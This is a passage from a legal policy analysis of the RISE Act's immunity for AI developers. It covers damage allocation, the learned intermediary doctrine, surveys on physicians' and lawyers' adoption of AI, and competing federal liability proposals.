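Under the RISE Act, the developer would pay nothing, and the result would depend on how the state divides damages. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from any defendant, which can then try to recover the other defendants' shares.

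| Rule | Developer pays | Physician pays | Patient left with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary tort law | $700,000 | $300,000 | No loss |
| Doctrine, with an adequate warning | $700,000 | $300,000 | No loss |
| RISE Act, several liability, jury may assign fault to the developer | $0 | $300,000 | $700,000 loss |
| RISE Act, several liability, jury may not assign fault to the developer | $0 | $1,000,000 | No loss |
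| RISE Act, joint and several liability | $0 | $1,000,000 | No loss |

The physician who paid the full $1,000,000 under joint and several liability would normally seek $700,000 from the developer. The bill would probably prevent this, since it preempts "any claim arising under State law" against an immune developer for a covered error, not only claims by patients. Some states impose joint liability only on defendants above a certain share of fault, often 50%. In those states the physician would owe $300,000, as long as the jury could count the developer's share of fault.

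The bill does not specify whether a jury may assign fault to an immune developer, and state courts could easily disagree. California's highest court has reached different results for other immunities. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), it counted the fault of an employer that workers' compensation law protected from suit. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), it refused to count the fault of tobacco companies because it interpreted the statute protecting them to mean that they had committed no legal wrong. The RISE Act grants immunity "from civil liability", which sounds more like the employer's protection. If courts read it that way, patients in states with several liability would bear most of the loss. One sentence in the bill could settle the question, but Lummis would then have to choose openly whether to burden patients or professionals.

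Now suppose the physician met the standard of care. Perhaps the recommended dose looked normal, the chart gave no sign of kidney disease, and any competent doctor would have prescribed it. The only fault is the developer's careless testing. The patient could recover the full $1,000,000 from the developer under ordinary law or under the doctrine, but would recover nothing in any state under the RISE Act. This is the hardest case for Lummis's argument because the physician committed no malpractice.

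The figures for ordinary tort law depend on the patient being able to win against a developer, which is far from certain today. According to the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, most courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, on the theory that it only makes recommendations and the physician decides. A negligence claim avoids the question of whether software is a product, but a court may still find no duty, as *Sampson* shows.

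The law is changing, however. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed design-defect claims over a chatbot to proceed because the chatbot can count as a product, although Etkin and Joralemon note that the case settled before any appeal. The RISE Act would stop much of this development when a professional uses the tool.

### Whether the doctrine should cover AI

Scholars disagree about extending the doctrine to AI, but even those more favorable to it mostly support much less protection than the bill would provide. Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may still protect a developer from failure-to-warn claims when the AI assists a clinician, for instance by suggesting doses in an electronic health record. They argue that there is no basis for this protection when a chatbot advises patients directly. The RISE Act makes the same distinction but protects developers from many more claims.

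*AI in Radiology*, a medical review, goes too far in describing the doctrine as preventing patients from suing device manufacturers directly. *Himes* shows that this is wrong as a general account of the law. If it were right, the doctrine would be almost identical to the bill. In a more typical ruling from January 2026, reported by Mealey's in *Judge* (2026), a federal judge in Alabama held that the distributor of a blood-clot filter had no duty to warn the patient, but dismissed only part of the case.

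The main objection to extending the doctrine is that it assumes doctors can evaluate what the manufacturer discloses. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, calls applying the doctrine to opaque generative AI a "categorical mismatch". A drug's label describes known effects that a doctor can compare with the patient's condition, but a language model can generate a convincing justification for a wrong answer. Xu argues that a busy clinician is then less able than the developer to detect the failure.

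Xu's main example closely resembles the dosing case. An AI system recommends the standard dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for an 82-year-old who qualifies for half that dose, and cites a guideline that does not exist. The example is weaker than Xu suggests, because a doctor could quickly look up the criteria for the lower dose in the drug's prescribing information. The objection is stronger for recommendations that draw on dozens of facts at once and cannot be checked against a simple reference. *Beyond Automation* similarly calls the doctrine a useful analogy that becomes strained when an individual clinician cannot realistically verify the system's behavior.

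Tschider (2025) is more concerned about compensation. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, she warns that judges who put too much trust in FDA oversight and physicians' expertise will leave more injured patients uncompensated. The RISE Act would write that trust in professionals into federal law, but without FDA oversight.

Software updates create a separate problem. A drug stays chemically the same after the doctor learns about it, but a developer can update a model every few weeks. Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026) lists the doctrine's application to updated software among the questions courts have not settled. The bill has an advantage over the doctrine here because it at least gives developers a definite deadline for revising their documents. Hogan Lovells adds that AI output is probabilistic, which makes it hard to say what an adequate warning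 would contain. A dosing tool might answer the same question correctly 99 times and dangerously once, and a doctor who knows this still cannot tell which answer is dangerous.

Under Xu's proposal, a developer's liability would increase as its system operated more independently of meaningful human review. Developers of systems that clinicians do review could earn a safe harbor. Besides disclosure, they would need built-in safeguards, compliance with regulations, and secure records of what the model recommended and how the clinician responded. Those records would let a court see whether the clinician had exercised any judgment.

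## The argument that clear federal rules would encourage investment and adoption

The RISE Act would protect developers much more than existing tort rules do, and Lummis justifies the added protection on economic grounds. According to her office's background notes, differing state liability standards discourage investment in professional AI. According to the bill's third finding, unclear liability slows the use of AI in professional services.

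The investment claim concerns developers and their investors, whom the bill would help directly by removing most of their liability. The adoption claim concerns doctors, lawyers and their employers, who might hesitate to use a product even if it was well funded. The bill would help them only indirectly, since they would still face malpractice suits under state law.

### Whether differing state laws deter investment

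A company deciding whether to build a dosing tool has to estimate what lawsuits will cost. If courts in one state treat software as a product and courts in another do not, the same flaw could cost the company a ruinous amount in the first state and little in the second. The company can charge enough to cover lawsuits in the first state, stay out of that state, or build something else. A large firm can spread its legal costs over many products, so the burden should fall hardest on startups.

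The argument is plausible, but no study appears to have measured whether differences in liability law affect investment in AI. The nearest thing to evidence is testimony from a hearing on May 8, 2025, five weeks before Lummis introduced the bill. According to the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Lummis asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. Altman thought it would be "quite bad" and found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation. None of the other three witnesses, all technology executives, disagreed when Lummis asked. One of them, Michael Intrator, head of the data center company CoreWeave, added that a large investment could become "trapped" in a state whose rules prevented its full use.

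These executives know what worries investors, but they would also benefit from fewer state rules. More importantly, they were discussing regulation, which specifies in advance what a company must do. Negligence law in every state mostly requires reasonable care. Car and drug manufacturers have sold their products nationally under state tort law for generations. States differ on matters such as how to divide damages, but a developer does not need a separate version of its product for each state.

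Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, said that year's new AI projects totaled over $1 trillion. His examples were data centers, so the figure is weak evidence about investment in dosing tools or legal software, but it suggests that state liability law was not holding back AI investment in general.

Even if the patchwork of state laws is a serious problem, immunity is only one way to fix it. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim against AI companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A federal claim that replaced state claims could give developers one national standard while leaving them liable. To justify immunity, Lummis also has to show that the liability itself is too heavy.

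### "Limitless exposure"

The attorney Felix Shipkevich makes this argument, saying that developers could face "limitless exposure" without some protection from liability. Lummis's office used a similar phrase, "unbounded legal risk", in a statement quoted in NBC News' *New GOP bill would protect AI companies from lawsuits*.

The best argument for this view is that a flaw in a dosing tool can injure patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a careless doctor injures only their own patients. Suppose doctors use the tool for 100,000 patients with kidney disease, it recommends a dangerous dose for 1% of them, and doctors catch nine out of ten of these errors. That leaves 100 injured patients. If each loses $1 million, the claims come to $100 million, which could easily exceed everything the product has earned. An investor who foresaw this might well invest elsewhere.

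The developer's potential liability is large but limited, because each patient would still have to win in court, which is far from certain under current law. It also grows with the number of people the product hurts, which gives the developer a reason to test the product. In this example, a trial on kidney patients would probably have cost far less than $100 million.

Developers deserve more sympathy when they fear lawsuits over output that nobody could have predicted, but the bill may not protect them from those suits. Congress could also limit developers' liability without abolishing it, for instance by capping the total damages a developer owes for a single flaw. A cap would protect a startup from ruin but still make it pay something for careless testing.

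Insurers price uncertain risks, so if they refused to cover AI developers or charged them very high premiums, the claim of excessive exposure would look much stronger. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, believes the legal system "remains ill-equipped to handle the risk AI presents", according to MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk*. Her view supports the complaint that the law is unsettled, but it is an opinion about physicians' malpractice risk, which the bill would not reduce, and it comes without figures on claims or premiums.

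### Whether the bill would make liability clearer

The bill would give developers that clearly met its conditions more certainty by settling a major question in all fifty states. In less clear cases, the parties would argue about whether the developer had met the conditions.

The 30-day deadline for updates, for example, can run from the discovery of a "new and material failure mode", which the bill does not define. Suppose the dosing tool's documents already warn that it sometimes recommends wrong doses, and three hospitals then report overdoses in kidney patients. The developer would describe the overdoses as examples of a known weakness, while a patient's lawyer would call them a new failure mode. They would also disagree about whether the developer discovered the problem on the day of the first complaint or when engineers reproduced the error, perhaps weeks later. Both sides would probably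 need expert witnesses to argue whether the model card was as rigorous as those of "industry peers".

Some differences between states would also remain. The bill does not define recklessness, so courts might borrow definitions from state law. It also covers only licensed or otherwise authorized professionals, and states do not all license the same occupations. A developer could therefore have immunity for a product in one state but not in another.

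Small companies that built on someone else's model would have an additional problem. The model specification includes any guiding document used in training, which a startup may have no way to obtain from its supplier. VentureBeat advised engineers to confirm, before a system went live, that every upstream vendor had published the required documents. A startup could apparently do everything it could and still fail to qualify because a large lab chose to keep its documents secret. That would be an odd result for a bill meant to encourage investment, since startups can least afford a large judgment.

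### What doctors and lawyers report

The adoption claim has better evidence. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew responses from 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Among those who ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, clear liability frameworks came first, with an average rank of 3.0, and 31% made them their top choice. Monitoring products after release came second (3.4), and more oversight of AI medical devices came third (3.6). Doctors want clearer liability, but many also want supervision that the RISE Act would not provide.

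An earlier AMA survey of 1,081 physicians gives more detail about which rules doctors would like, beyond a general wish for clarity. According to HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians’ collective temperature on current, planned use of AI*, their main conditions for adopting AI were assurance that they would not be liable for its mistakes, malpractice insurance that covered those mistakes, and privacy for patient data. The bill offers none of these, and it might even make doctors more cautious, because a doctor who shared the fault with an immune developer could have to pay the whole award.

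Doctors have adopted AI quickly without the bill. The American Medical Association found that the share of physicians using at least one AI application in their practice rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. (Its headline figure of 81% also includes those who were unsure which applications their practice offered.) Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found an increase from 47% to 63% in less than a year, Healthcare Dive reported. More than 70% of Doximity's respondents named accuracy and reliability as a top barrier to adoption, and nearly half named legal and regulatory uncertainty, which could include privacy law or device approval as well as liability.

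AI use has also risen among lawyers, although surveys disagree about how much. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports on a fall 2025 survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a legal software company. Sixty-nine percent used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% in the previous survey. But Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think Of AI* (2025) had already put use among lawyers at 54% in March 2025, up from 35% a year earlier. The surveys reached different groups, and 83% of 8am's respondents worked alone or in firms of five or fewer lawyers.

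LawNext does not list liability among the main barriers for law firms. Respondents cited data security (46%), ethical concerns (42%), attorney-client privilege (39%), and distrust of the results (39%). Some of these answers may reflect fear of malpractice, since a lawyer who distrusts a tool's results is presumably thinking about the consequences of filing them. Still, a new immunity for developers would do nothing about data security or privilege.

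Use of generative AI has grown just as fast in other professions. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax, corporate risk and government across more than two dozen countries. Forty percent worked for organizations that used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier.

This growth shows that unclear liability has not stopped professionals from using AI. Adoption might still have been faster under clearer rules, but there is no comparison group to test this.

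Adoption totals also don't show what professionals use AI for. In the AMA survey, 39% of physicians used it to summarize medical research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a poor summary, so this is roughly what one would expect if fear of liability kept doctors from riskier uses. It could equally be that doctors think AI is not accurate enough for diagnosis, or find that it saves them more time on paperwork.

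Tinglong Dai, a business analytics expert, has modeled how the threat of malpractice suits affects doctors' decisions to use AI. His team's model predicted that doctors would consult it least when they are unsure of the best treatment, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023). If the model is right, liability discourages AI use in the difficult cases where a second opinion could be most valuable, though overall adoption could still look healthy. This is probably the best support for the bill's third finding. But the model concerns doctors' own liability, so it supports protecting doctors more than it supports protecting developers.

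*Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, by Mostafapour, Fortier and colleagues, examined the concerns of physicians in Canada and found that they too were uncertain about who is legally responsible when they use AI. Many of their inquiries involved administrative tools rather than diagnosis. Besides liability, they needed guidance on consent, privacy and vendor contracts, which the RISE Act does not address.

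### Light regulation and enforceable standards

Advocates of faster AI development often ask for "light touch" regulation, a phrase Cruz and Altman both used at the May 2025 hearing. Lummis did not use it, but she expressed a similar view, complaining that the European Union had chosen to "regulate first and ask questions later". She also described the AI frameworks under consideration in states such as California and Texas as "significantly burdensome".

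The RISE Act fits that outlook, since it would create no regulator, license or fine. The "enforceable standards" that Lummis promised on X would therefore be enforced only indirectly, when a developer claimed immunity and an injured patient showed that the developer had not met one of the conditions. The developer would then face an ordinary lawsuit, but no penalty for its secrecy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a "stick" and immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure as a "carrot". Immunity is worth more to developers when patients are more likely to win against them under current law. If patients can rarely win, few companies will reveal their system prompts to get the bill's immunity. More companies will disclose if patients can often win, but patients will then be giving up a more valuable right to sue.

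Daniel Kokotajlo's objection to the opt-out is serious because a lab with a valuable secret, or something embarrassing in its model specification, might prefer to risk lawsuits and publish nothing. Congress could prevent this by making disclosure compulsory, but the bill would then resemble the state regulation that Lummis dislikes. According to VentureBeat, Kokotajlo's group regards the bill as a step forward but thinks more is needed on openness.

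His concern about delay would be easier to address. A developer could reasonably need 30 days to rewrite a model card but could send doctors a two-line warning about overdoses the same afternoon. The bill could set a much shorter deadline for urgent warnings and keep the existing one for the full documents.

Redaction is more difficult. Kokotajlo fears that companies will hide too much, while VentureBeat points out that published prompts and failure modes could give attackers "a richer target map". The bill does not allow redactions for security reasons, so a developer with a genuine security concern would have to publish the material or give up its immunity. Having an official review redactions in confidence would help with both problems, but it would require the kind of regulator the bill currently avoids.

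### Lummis's other statements on AI

Lummis has said little about liability in her other statements on AI. At the May hearing, she moved on from the patchwork to ask about permits for data centers, natural gas and small nuclear reactors. In a 2025 op-ed for Fox News, she called for an AI industry that was "private-sector led" and praised President Trump's plan to remove regulations that slow the construction of data centers. In *Wyoming Baseload Energy is Trump's Secret Weapon in AI War Against China*, a September 2025 article for Cowboy State Daily, she argued that Wyoming's coal, gas and uranium were the key to beating China.

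Neither op-ed mentions liability, although Lummis had already introduced the RISE Act when she wrote them. The omission suggests that she sees energy and permits as bigger obstacles to American AI than lawsuits. It doesn't prove that she had lost interest in the bill, because both op-eds were about other subjects.

Lummis's position on the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is unclear. The moratorium would have blocked state "legal impediments" concerning the design, performance, documentation and liability of AI systems, PYMNTS reported. In June 2025, Senate Republicans instead proposed withholding federal broadband money from states that regulated AI, according to NBC News.

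Lummis's complaints about state frameworks suggest some sympathy for a moratorium on state AI laws, but she does not appear to have endorsed one publicly. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Lummis voted to remove it, but so did Cruz, who had championed it, so her vote is weak evidence of her view of the policy. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for a shorter period of three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

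### Proposals to widen developers' liability

Several proposals from 2026 would make developers easier to sue. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Senators from both parties argued that such liability would give companies more incentive to prevent these attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Lummis expects liability to reduce investment, while these senators expect it to make companies more careful. On October 7, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.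 Another Senate proposal would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a plan to preempt some state AI laws that would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.
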